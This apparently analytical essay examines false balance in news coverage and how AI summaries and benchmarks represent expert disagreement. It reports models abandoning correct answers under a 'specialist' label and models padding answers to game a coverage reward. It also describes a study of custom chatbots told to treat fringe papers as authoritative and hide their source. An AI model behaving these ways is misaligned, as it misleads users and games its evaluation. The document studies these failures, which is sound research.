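The best-known study of false balance, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the human contribution, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised the human contribution, but balanced accounts became the most common kind from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news.

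Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do about warming. In 78% of them, options ranging from voluntary to mandatory and from cautious to urgent got roughly equal attention, which the study counted as bias too. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding about causes, objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is sound, because whether emission cuts should be mandatory depends on costs and values as well as physics, and some of the study's evidence for a consensus on action came from a treaty between governments. A story can balance views on a carbon tax and still be clear about what causes warming.

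The study analysed articles, not readers, so it can't show how much harm the articles did. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), an earlier post on the same blog, notes that surveys had repeatedly found that the American public accepted the scientific consensus despite this coverage.

The figures are also out of date, although researchers still cite them as evidence of a continuing problem. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, 6% were falsely balanced and 4% denied or played down the human role. Some papers did much worse, such as Canada's *National Post*, where 71% of articles reflected the consensus. The two studies covered different papers and used different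 categories, and the newer one included letters and editorials, so the fall from 53% to 6% is not an exact measure of the change. Still, a summary that cited only the 2004 study would make false balance look far more common in newspapers than it was by 2019.

### One comment from each side

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether printing the numbers next to the quotations is enough to prevent false balance. About 400 Americans each saw one statement from the University of Chicago's panel of economists, with the percentages who agreed, were uncertain and disagreed. Some saw only these percentages, while others also saw clearly labeled comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

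| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panelists share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Surge pricing for taxis raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

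Koehler asked participants to estimate the probability in the last column, which is the sum of the squares of the three shares. They also rated how far the economists agreed and predicted how many of 20 further economists would accept the statement. On the combined measure, people who saw the comments perceived clearly less agreement about the first two statements than people who didn't, and about the same agreement on the last two. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough about the first two to guide policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

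The effect was weakest, and not statistically significant, for the prediction about 20 further economists. Comments may therefore change a reader's general impression more than they change a numerical prediction, though a single non-significant result can't establish that.

The choice of comment probably matters too. The economist who disagreed about surge pricing wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A reader who saw that comment might think the panel was more united about the policy than the vote suggested.

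Three experiments with film reviews gave similar results. Participants estimated each film's overall score from the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made participants slightly worse at distinguishing acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was largest when they had to rate each excerpt, which ensured that they read it. In that version, the average estimate for the acclaimed films was 84 out of 100 with the extreme excerpts and 89 without, while the average for the mediocre films was about 54 either way.

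Koehler offers several possible explanations, including that people may not discount a comment enough when they know that someone chose it for being unusual, or that they may take a pair of comments as a sign that the two sides are equal. One untested remedy is to show comments in proportion to how common each view is. With a 97 to 3 split, however, a summary would need about 32 majority comments for each dissenting one, and few summaries have room for that.

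Everyone in these experiments saw the numbers, so the results measure the distortion that remains when readers have them, not how much the numbers help. Other studies have tested "weight-of-evidence" statements, which tell readers what most experts think. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered the consensus that readers perceived, even when a consensus view appeared alongside. Reading a weight-of-evidence statement afterwards reduced the influence of the contrarian views. Koehler also cites a study of the discredited link between vaccines and autism, in which figures for expert opinion worked better with a photograph of scientists who represented the majority.

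In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, the effect of a contrarian view did not depend on the contrarian's expertise. Readers apparently don't reliably discount a dissenter who knows little about the subject, so a summary has to make that lack of expertise clear or leave the dissenter out.

### Objections to reporting the spread

Some experts know more about a question than others, and a simple count ignores this. A summary can partly correct for it by giving separate figures for different groups, as the survey of Earth scientists did for confirmed climate experts. But the result can depend on who counts as an expert. If only homeopaths count as experts on homeopathy, nearly all the experts will agree that it works. A fair definition would include people in neighbouring fields whose methods bear on the question, such as specialists in clinical trials.

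A consensus can also be wrong, as the early forecasts of ozone loss showed. But a summary can report the spread of opinion without endorsing the majority view, and doing so shows readers that there are critics who might turn out to be right. Social pressure is harder to deal with, because it can keep dissent out of the record being summarised. If junior researchers are afraid to disagree in public, a reported 97% agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. A summary can at least report whether the experts answered anonymously.

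Interest groups can exploit a rule that dissent must be reported. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a proposal, leaked in 1998, by industry opponents of climate action to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. Its media budget was $600,000, and one measure of its success was to be the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A summary can make this tactic less effective by including how few dissenters there are and who pays them, but Koehler's results suggest that some of the effect would remain. Leaving out all small minorities would remove it, but would also exclude those with good evidence.

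A short summary nearly always has room to say how many experts agree, since "Ninety-seven of 100 agreed" is only four words. Explaining the reasons for each position takes much more space, and dividing that space according to how many experts hold each position can be a serious mistake.

### Two panels that split 97 to 3

In a hypothetical example, a hundred people judge whether a dam is safe for another ten years. Ninety-seven say it is and three say it is not. In one version, the 97 are dam engineers, and the three are a dentist, an astronomer and a linguist who have read about the dam online. In the other, all hundred are dam engineers. The 97 rely on the original plans and an old inspection, while the three drilled into the foundations last month and found a large cavity.

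A 500-word summary that divided its space by the number of experts on each side would give the three dissenters 15 words in either version. That is too many for the dentist and his allies, because the relevant experts are unanimous, and far too few for the engineers with the drill. Suppose the old evidence justified a 99% chance that the dam was safe, and a cavity like this is 500 times as likely in an unsafe dam as in a safe one. Finding the cavity then raises the odds that the dam is unsafe from 1:99 to 500:99, a probability of about 83%. The 97 might well change their minds if they saw the results.

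| Rule | Three without relevant expertise | Three with the decisive data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 250 words for people who know little about dams | 250 words on the cavity, and as many on opinions formed without knowing of it |
| Proportional space | 15 words that make them look like a small expert minority | 15 words on the most important fact |
| Weighting by evidence | Nothing, or a clause saying who they are | The cavity first, then the 97 and the fact that they have not seen the results |

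Giving each side equal space works better in the second version than in the first, but only by luck, because the rule ignores what anyone knows. Conveying the spread of views among relevant experts works in both versions, but only if the dentist isn't counted as one of them. The summary also has to explain what each side's judgement rests on, because reporting only "97 to 3" in the second version would be accurate but could get people killed.

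Weighting by evidence gives the best results here, but somebody has to judge the evidence. In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting*, Gerken (2019) describes a similar tension in science journalism between presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony. News organisations don't always specify in their rules which kind of weight they mean. In a policy Koehler quotes, the BBC asks journalists to establish the weight of "scientific agreement", while the handbook of the American broadcaster NPR refers to the "balance of evidence". Both rules would exclude the dentist, but in the second version the BBC's would favour the 97 and NPR's the three.

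A summariser that can't judge the evidence can still report facts that are easier to check, such as who has examined the new data, whether others can inspect it, and whether the majority has replied. These facts help because fringe groups often claim to be like the three engineers with the drill, and drilled samples that anyone can examine are a better reason to take three people seriously than their confidence is. An automatic rule that requires a statement on each side, like DeepTRACE's, would penalise a correct summary of the first version. The specialists who graded answers about cuprates could at least judge each question separately, so they could mark down an answer that gave rival views too much space.

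### How language models treat experts and fringe papers

An AI summariser has to weigh sources too, and it may respond to an expert's title instead of the evidence. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. The models then received a message that another assistant disagreed. Some messages described this assistant as a specialist in the field but gave no reasons for the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

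Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers that a model reverses and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Reversals therefore raise accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. In a version where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started with 91.8% of its answers right. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points (0.082 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.277 ≈ −0.197).

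In the main test, disagreement from a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. Part of this loss comes from the test's design, because the "specialist" was another assistant that always contradicted the model's first answer. It was therefore wrong every time the model was right, which is nine times out of ten for a model with 90% accuracy. Real specialists are right more often than that, so deferring to them would lower accuracy less.

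The effect of the label is more informative, because Tang and Lin could compare identical arguments attributed to a specialist and to an anonymous assistant. The specialist label increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three older models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Models also responded to warnings about the source. In a related test, GPT-5.6-terra reversed 13.6% of its answers when a specialist disagreed, but 9.2% when the message added that the specialist might be wrong.

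None of these tests involved writing a summary. If summarisers respond to titles in the same way, that would help with the dentist, whose title is irrelevant to dams, but not with the three engineers, who have the same title as the other 97 and differ only in what they have seen. Repetition swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, and it could put the three at a further disadvantage because 97 people can repeat a claim more often than three.

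To study fringe sources, Collins and colleagues built two custom versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive of unconventional science. They instructed both to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal where they came from. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the custom version never scored more than 2. The custom version described gravitational waves, for instance, as oscillations of the "quantum vacuum" instead of ripples in spacetime.

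The altered models followed their instructions, so the experiment shows how easily someone can build a misleading tool, not how models weigh fringe papers by default. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the model didn't need retraining. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the papers and the instructions. A user who uploads ten papers from one camp without such instructions might get a more sceptical answer.

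Collins and colleagues think that ordinary models usually reproduce mainstream science because mainstream writing dominates what is online. That may help less with claims that nobody has discussed yet. The researchers asked several models to write up an invented discovery by the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of a thousand solar masses. Only one or two of the models pointed out that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the pair. The prompt presented the discovery as fact, which may have discouraged objections. But a finding that only three engineers know about would also be new to the model, and nothing online would help it tell whether the cavity was real.

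## Measuring how well a summary conveys the spread of views

Testing whether a summary conveys the spread of views requires comparing it with something, such as a list of the positions people hold, the summary's source documents, or a survey of the experts. The scores below start with the one that captures the least about how a disagreement is structured. Each score can be high even when the summary is misleading.

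### Coverage and validity

The simplest check ignores numbers and looks only at which positions a summary mentions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define two fractions:

coverage = (real positions that the summary mentions) / (all real positions)

validity = (real positions that the summary mentions) / (all positions that the summary mentions)

If experts hold four positions and a summary mentions five, of which three are real, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Leaving out a position lowers coverage. Inventing one lowers validity, as does averaging two camps into a middle view that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani want both fractions because either is easy to raise alone. Listing every conceivable opinion gives a summary a coverage of 1, and mentioning only one popular opinion gives it a validity of 1.

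Even together, the fractions can't detect false balance. Suppose the positions in the running example are "agree", "disagree" and "neither". The summary "Some experts agree, some disagree and some do neither" scores 1 on both fractions, and would still do so if 97 of the hundred experts agreed, two disagreed and one did neither.

The result also depends on what counts as one position. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates a similar pair of fractions with uses for a rope. People suggested lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggested lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Coverage, the share of human answers that the model matches, is 3/4 because the model's lasso answer matches two of the human ones. If those two counted as one idea, coverage would be 2/3.

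Yang and colleagues also estimated a realistic top score by measuring how well a second sample of people covered the answers of the first. The result was about 0.89 on each of three creative tasks. Five fairly small language models averaged between 0.35 and 0.47, although at least 94% of their answers fell within the human range. The models disproportionately missed unusual answers. The tasks included *Harry Potter* fan fiction, so the scores are weak evidence about expert opinion. But a coverage score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a careful person would achieve, and few other tests in this field provide that comparison.

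### OvertonBench

To measure coverage, someone has to decide which real positions to list. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed that a model should present all the reasonable answers when a question has no single correct one. They called this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

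The part about the population suits moral and political questions better than technical ones, because much of the public may believe something that every expert rejects. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window could lead to false balance. They suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

OvertonBench is a test based on this idea, with positions drawn from participants' votes. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a pool of 60 on subjects such as politics, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their view. They then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

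Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's members rate the model's answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. This standard is stricter than requiring an answer to mention each viewpoint, since an answer that dismissed a minority as "a few cranks" would mention them, but they would hardly feel represented.

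The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers includes it raises the score to only 0.69. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores don't apply to current systems.

The basic score gives every viewpoint the same weight, however few people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. They found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed viewpoint (5%) would get 2/6, or 0.33, on the basic score, but about 0.66 on the weighted one.

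The weighted version rewards answers that focus on the most common view. Representing only the largest group on every question would give an average score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models scored. Neither version measures whether an answer indicates how common each view is, so a reader of a high-scoring answer on gun control might not learn which of the six views is most common.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the OvertonScore can only improve as an answer adds perspectives, even though including one group's view may put another group off and long answers are harder to read. They propose measuring approval instead. They aim for an answer that both sides approve of equally and that can't be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less.

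In one study, 7,434 Americans stated their positions on issues such as abortion and immigration and rated AI answers about them. Answers with one short paragraph for each side met the study's target most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. People preferred answers that took their side, but by less than 10%.

Asking members of each scientific camp whether a summary describes them fairly would be useful, but equal approval is a bad target when one side has far better evidence. In the dam example, the dentist and his two allies would be happiest with a summary that gave them half the space. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

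### Automated scores for coverage

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and some of that person's ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. This was only slightly better than predicting the average of the person's seven other ratings, a method that does not use the answer at all and was off by 0.70.

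They also report that the judge ranks the models much as people do, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. However, the test replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easy to get. When all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The largest discrepancy is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranks first and people rank seventh. The human scores on these 15 political questions were close together, so some differences in ranking are to be expected, but a developer who relied on this judge could easily have picked the wrong model.

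Training models to raise an automated coverage score can make their answers longer with little benefit. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives. Without a second reward for keeping the perspectives distinct, the models' answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to raise coverage. On questions with five reference perspectives, a separate measure of how well the answers matched them was 53.9 out of 100 without the second reward and 54.6 with it.

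The reference lists were repetitive too. In the data that Fu and colleagues started from, more than half of the 31,028 lists contained at least one perspective that repeated another in different words. Scoring a summary against such a list would reward it twice for including the repeated idea or penalize it twice for leaving the idea out.

Reference positions can also come from public discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split Reddit comments into atomic claims, grouped the claims by meaning and checked how many groups a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief, which fits the earlier evidence that AI answers follow the slant of a question. A peer reviewer of the paper objected that the method mostly captures whether a view is present, not how common it is. Nearly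 every coverage score has this limitation, which is serious when summarizing expert opinion.

### ConflictScore

When there is no survey, evaluators can still compare a summary with the documents it draws on. Most automatic fact-checks treat those documents as a single source, so a claim passes if any of them supports it, even if the others all contradict it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for claims that some documents support and others contradict.

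A language model first splits the summary into atomic claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, which is meant to reward statements that mention both sides. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The labels give two scores:

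count score = (claims in conflict) / (all claims)

ratio score = average over all claims of (contradicting documents) / (supporting + contradicting documents)

The count score is the proportion of the summary that is contested. The ratio score also reflects how lopsided each dispute is. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,293 items, each with a claim and a set of documents that did or did not conflict over it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.94. Of the 50 errors they examined, 28 were mistakes in the test data, so the labelling may be slightly better than that.

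But only 434 of the items concern questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The others contain deliberately false passages or ambiguous questions, such as what a town's population is when no year is given. And the test shows that the method can find conflicts between documents, but not that a summary with a good score is fair.

A second experiment adds to that doubt. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. They tested three levels of instruction about disagreement. The table shows the count scores.

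| Instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflict | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.539 |
| Hedge and acknowledge conflicts | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| Detailed rules, including attribution to sources | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.558 |

Asking for balance barely changed the scores, and Qwen3 scored worse with the detailed rules than with no instruction. The models may have ignored the instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the detailed rules produced sentences such as "A reports X, while B reports Y". If the software splits such a sentence in two, each half gives only one side and counts as a conflicting claim.

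Seven chess studies reported a benefit for school performance and four reported none, not counting the unclear ones.

| Summary | Count score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| "Chess training improves school performance." | 1 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| "Some studies find a benefit and others find none", kept as one claim | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | 1 | (4/11 + 7/11) / 2 = 0.50 |
| "Chess is a board game." | 0 | 0 |

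The balanced sentence gets a perfect score if the software keeps it whole, because every study supports part of it. If the software splits it, it may score worse than the one-sided summary. The sentence about board games gets a perfect score because no study contradicts it, and an empty summary would too, because it contains no claims to contradict. Measuring coverage alongside ConflictScore would expose the problem with both the board games sentence and the empty summary.

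The ratio score also has the faults of vote counting, because it gives every document equal weight. If 97 papers call a dam safe and three call it unsafe, the summary "The dam is safe" gets a ratio score of 0.03, close to perfect, whatever the three papers found. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the equal weighting and suggest adding a rating for each source's reliability.

### The Objectivity Score

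A report can mention both sides of a dispute and still back the wrong one. Dong, You and colleagues (2026), in *Super Research*, try to measure this with an Objectivity Score, one of several scores in a benchmark of 300 difficult research questions. For each question, AI agents and human experts built a reference graph, a network that links facts and their sources to the conclusions they support. On each disputed point, the graph provides a level of support from 0 to 10 for a thesis and for its antithesis. An AI auditor then rates how strongly a report supports each of the two. If the report's ratings are S₁ and S₂ and the reference levels are R₁ and R₂,

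E = |S₁ − R₁| + |S₂ − R₂|

score = 100 − 5E

Unlike coverage, this measure can detect false balance. If the reference levels are 9 and 1, a report rated 5 and 5 has an error of 8 and scores 60, while a report rated 9 and 1 scores 100. The reference levels reflect evidence, not the number of experts on each side. In the dam example, a good graph would therefore give the cavity as much weight as the evidence supports, as long as the graph's builders knew about the cavity.

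The published results are hard to take at face value. The best of twelve systems, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, scored 36.5, which corresponds to an average error of 12.7 out of a possible 20. The worst scored 30.3. But a report rated 5 for both sides on everything would score at least 50 without any research, because it can't be more than 5 points out on either side. Random ratings would also average at least 50.

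Twelve research systems are unlikely to all describe disputes less accurately than a random number generator. Their scores may be low because the auditor rated both sides 0 whenever a report didn't discuss the disputed point. With reference levels of 6 and 7, for instance, such a report would score 35, which is in the range of the published results. If so, the score mostly measured omission, and low scores are weak evidence that the reports were one-sided.

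Dong and colleagues also describe a "defensive" style in OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which they say combines high objectivity with little useful detail. Their results don't support this description, since its score of 31.2 ranked ninth of the twelve. The concern is still reasonable, because a vague report that gives each side a paragraph and makes no firm claims would score well on any dispute where the reference levels are close to 5 and 5.

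### The distance between two distributions

The remaining approach compares the actual distribution of expert opinion, usually from a survey, with the distribution that a summary leads its readers to imagine. Sorensen and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance as one way to compare a model's answers with a population's, and it works well on a rating scale. Imagine the hundred experts as counters on a board with five squares. The distance is the smallest total number of steps that would turn one arrangement of counters into the other, divided by the number of counters. As a formula, it is

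W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃| + |F₄ − G₄|

where Fₖ is the share of experts who chose rating k or lower and Gₖ is the share that the reader imagines. A distance of 0 means that the reader has the distribution exactly right, and the largest possible distance on this scale is 4. (A single-number measure of agreement can be identical for two very different groups, but this distance is zero only when the two distributions match.)

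Suppose readers of the three summaries in the running example imagine the distributions below. Summary A was "Most experts agree", B was "Experts are moderately favourable", and C reported that just over half agree and three in ten strongly disagree. The last column gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wasserstein | Total variation |
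|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 45 | | |
| Reader of A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Reader of B | 5 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reader of C | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Even guess | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For A, the shares of experts at or below each rating are 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55, but the reader imagines them as 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. The differences are 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. They add up to 0.85, so the reader has misplaced the experts by an average of 0.85 points.

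Total variation is the share of experts placed in the wrong category, however far that category is from the right one. It makes A look twice as good as B. The Wasserstein distance is almost the same for both, because a reader of A misplaces 30 experts by nearly three points each, while a reader of B misplaces 60 by one and a half. Total variation is the better choice when positions have no natural order, as with the rival explanations of superconductivity, because the distance between positions is then meaningless.

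The last row represents someone who has read nothing and guesses that the experts are spread evenly over the scale. That guess is closer to the truth than the picture A or B gives, so on these assumptions both summaries would leave a reader worse informed about the spread of views than no summary at all.

A summary can score well on distance and still leave out an important view. If 97 engineers strongly agree that a dam is safe and three who have found a cavity in it strongly disagree, a summary that omits the three may lead a reader to think that all 100 strongly agree. That reader is off by only 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 points. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example, in which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation is just 0.1, although the prediction omits an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend combining a distance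 with a separate check for missing answers, which coverage provides.

Correct totals can also hide errors about who believes what. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an answer, and a model swaps the two percentages. The overall split is still 50 to 50, so the distance for the whole population is zero. A summary that swapped the economists' and engineers' views could get a perfect score in the same way.

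A summary that gave only the five percentages would score 0 without giving a reason for any position. It would also be no more accurate than the survey behind it.

### Asking readers what they took away

The imagined distributions in the table are assumptions. "Most experts agree" has no fixed numerical meaning, and if A's readers pictured 10, 10, 10, 30 and 40 instead, the distance would be 0.60. Finding out what readers picture requires asking them. The design below is a proposed test that has not been run.

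The researchers would choose questions for which there is a good survey of experts, such as the published votes of panels of economists. They would randomly assign each reader to see one of several summaries, no summary, or the survey results. Each reader would then answer one question: "Out of 100 experts, how many do you think chose each of these answers?" The answers would include "no opinion".

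The group without a summary is essential, because people bring their own beliefs and may not guess evenly. It allows a score that is easier to interpret than a raw distance:

recovery = 1 − (average distance with the summary) / (average distance without it)

A score of 1 means readers recovered the distribution perfectly, 0 means the summary didn't help, and a negative score means it misled them. With the invented figures in the table and an even split as the baseline guess, C would score 0.9, A −0.7 and B −0.8. Even the group that saw the survey results is unlikely to score exactly 1, and its shortfall would show how much error comes from carelessness or trouble with percentages.

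The researchers should calculate the distance for each user before averaging. Suppose half the town's flood experts expect 0.2 m and half expect 1.4 m, but an AI system tells half its users that all the experts expect 0.2 m and the other half that they all expect 1.4 m. If the researchers pooled the users' answers first, the pool would match the experts' views. Yet every user would be wrong about half the experts, with an average distance of 0.6 m.

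The test would need only about 112 readers per summary to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points between two summaries, if individual distances had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That standard deviation is a guess, and a small pilot study could replace it with a measured one.

AI readers would cost less than human ones. Another part of Dong and colleagues' benchmark already uses one: a language model answers questions about each report's topic using only the report. The best system's reports allowed it to answer 26.5% of the questions. But an AI reader may have learned a field's views in training, and could fill in what a bad summary left out. Using surveys published after the model's training would reduce this problem, as would testing the AI reader without a summary to measure how well it does on its own. The discrepancy over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OvertonBench is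 a good reason to compare AI readers with human ones before relying on them.

The distribution of views is also only part of a disagreement, so the test should ask readers to match each camp with its main reason and to say whether either side has evidence the other has not seen. A summary of the engineers' views on the dam that reported only "97 to 3" would score very well on the numbers but fail these questions.

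When a conclusion depends on several claims, as with the flood barrier, readers should estimate support for the conclusion as well as for each claim.

Finally, readers may copy a percentage correctly and still form the wrong impression, as Koehler's experiment with the economists' votes suggests. It would therefore be worth asking readers how united the experts seem as well as what the numbers are, and asking again a week later, when many will have forgotten the percentages.

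## Ways to make summaries keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to ask for balance, but this barely changed the ConflictScores of the models Liu and colleagues tested. Giving NotebookLM carefully chosen papers improved its answers on cuprates, but it still left out most of the evidence. With both remedies, one model still combines the positions and writes them up in a single step. Researchers have also tried combining the positions before the model writes, keeping a record of which source supports what, and having experts revise the model's draft.

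### Merging opinions before the model writes

Belief merging looks for the set of beliefs closest overall to those of a group of sources. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used it on film reviews so that the language model would not have to choose which opinions to keep. They tested it on 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 94 reviews each.

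A model with 72 billion parameters first reads each review and records whether the critic liked seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Software then considers every possible verdict, meaning every way of marking the seven aspects good (1) or bad (0). There are 2⁷ = 128 of them. For each verdict it calculates

total distance = Σ |verdict's mark − critic's score|

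where the sum runs over all critics and all the aspects that each critic mentions. It keeps the verdict with the smallest total, or averages the verdicts that tie for smallest. A language model then turns each of the seven marks into a sentence and the seven sentences into a paragraph.

Aghaebe and colleagues describe this as a compromise "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting". But the formula in their appendix amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. The total distance is the sum of seven separate totals, one per aspect, and no rule links the aspects, so the software can minimise each total on its own. Suppose n critics mention the plot and their scores add up to S. Calling the plot good costs n − S and calling it bad costs S, so "good" wins whenever the average score is above one half. If every score is 0 or 1, that means whenever most critics liked the plot. (If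 critics can give scores in between, an enthusiast can outvote two lukewarm colleagues, since 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 average 0.57.)

An invented example shows what this loses. Six of ten critics like the plot, and nine of the ten like the visuals.

| Plot | Visuals | Distance on plot | Distance on visuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bad | Good | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Good | Bad | 4 | 9 | 13 |
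| Bad | Bad | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The first verdict wins, just as it would if all ten critics liked both. The prompt for the writing model contains only the winning marks, so it omits the fact that four of the ten critics disliked the plot. This applies majority framing to each aspect separately.

Merging can keep more of the disagreement when a rule links the claims, as in the earlier example of three experts who all oppose a flood barrier for different reasons. Without a rule, merging accepts all three premises but rejects the barrier, as the majority votes did. Suppose the software may consider only consistent sets of beliefs, in which the town builds the barrier exactly when all three premises hold. Three sets then tie for closest, each with a total distance of 4, and these are the three experts' own views. A summary that printed all three would keep the whole disagreement. The film experiment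 had no rules linking its claims.

GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on several criteria. The table gives the scores for contrast, which is how clearly a summary shows that reviewers disagreed. In the first method, adapted from Fusion-of-N, the model writing the summary gets all the reviews and instructions to synthesise them. In the second, it answers a series of questions about the reviews before it writes.

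| Model writing the summary | All reviews at once | Questions first | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | not tested | 5.13 |

Merging greatly improved the poor summaries from the two LLaMA models, made little difference to those from the Qwen models and made GPT-5's worse. GPT-5's merged summaries scored slightly higher, though, on preserving whether opinions were positive or negative and on being supported by the reviews. Adding the Fusion-of-N technique to the writing step raised GPT-5's contrast score only to 5.35.

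Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that structure can substitute for a more capable model, but their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the 72-billion-parameter model had already read the reviews in every merged run. LLaMA 3B only had to join seven sentences. When given the reviews of one film, *The Words*, both LLaMA models produced programming code or instructions instead of a summary, so some of their improvement may come from having an easier task. A fairer comparison would give the LLaMA models the same extracted opinions without the merge.

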